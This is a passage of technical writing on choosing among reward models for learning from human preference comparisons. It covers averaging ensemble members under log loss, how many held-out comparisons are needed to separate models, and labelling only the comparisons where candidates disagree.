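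The average of the members should be on the list too. Log loss is a convex function of the reward difference, so the average reward's log loss is never higher than the members' average log loss. It may or may not be lower than the best member's.

With only two or three thousand held-out comparisons, the confidence set would probably still contain most of the 25 models. Accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across the 3-billion-parameter summary models, so two of them typically differ by about 1.1 points. Models from different pretraining runs disagreed on 22% of pairs of sampled summaries. If they disagree equally often on held-out comparisons, the developer needs about 6,600 comparisons for an even chance of removing the worse of two models 1.1 points apart.

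The procedure would not remove a liking for lists that all the members share. Adding reward models built on other language models might help.

If the loss is accuracy, the developer can skip labelling the comparisons on which every candidate prefers the same response. For two models that disagree on 22% of comparisons, people need to judge only about 1,500 of the 6,600. With more candidates, the developer can skip fewer comparisons, because the candidates disagree on more of them. The developer should label all the comparisons on which the candidates disagree, or a random sample of those. Labelling only the most extreme disagreements, as Luo and colleagues did, would find the model that is best on extreme cases, which may not be the best one overall.
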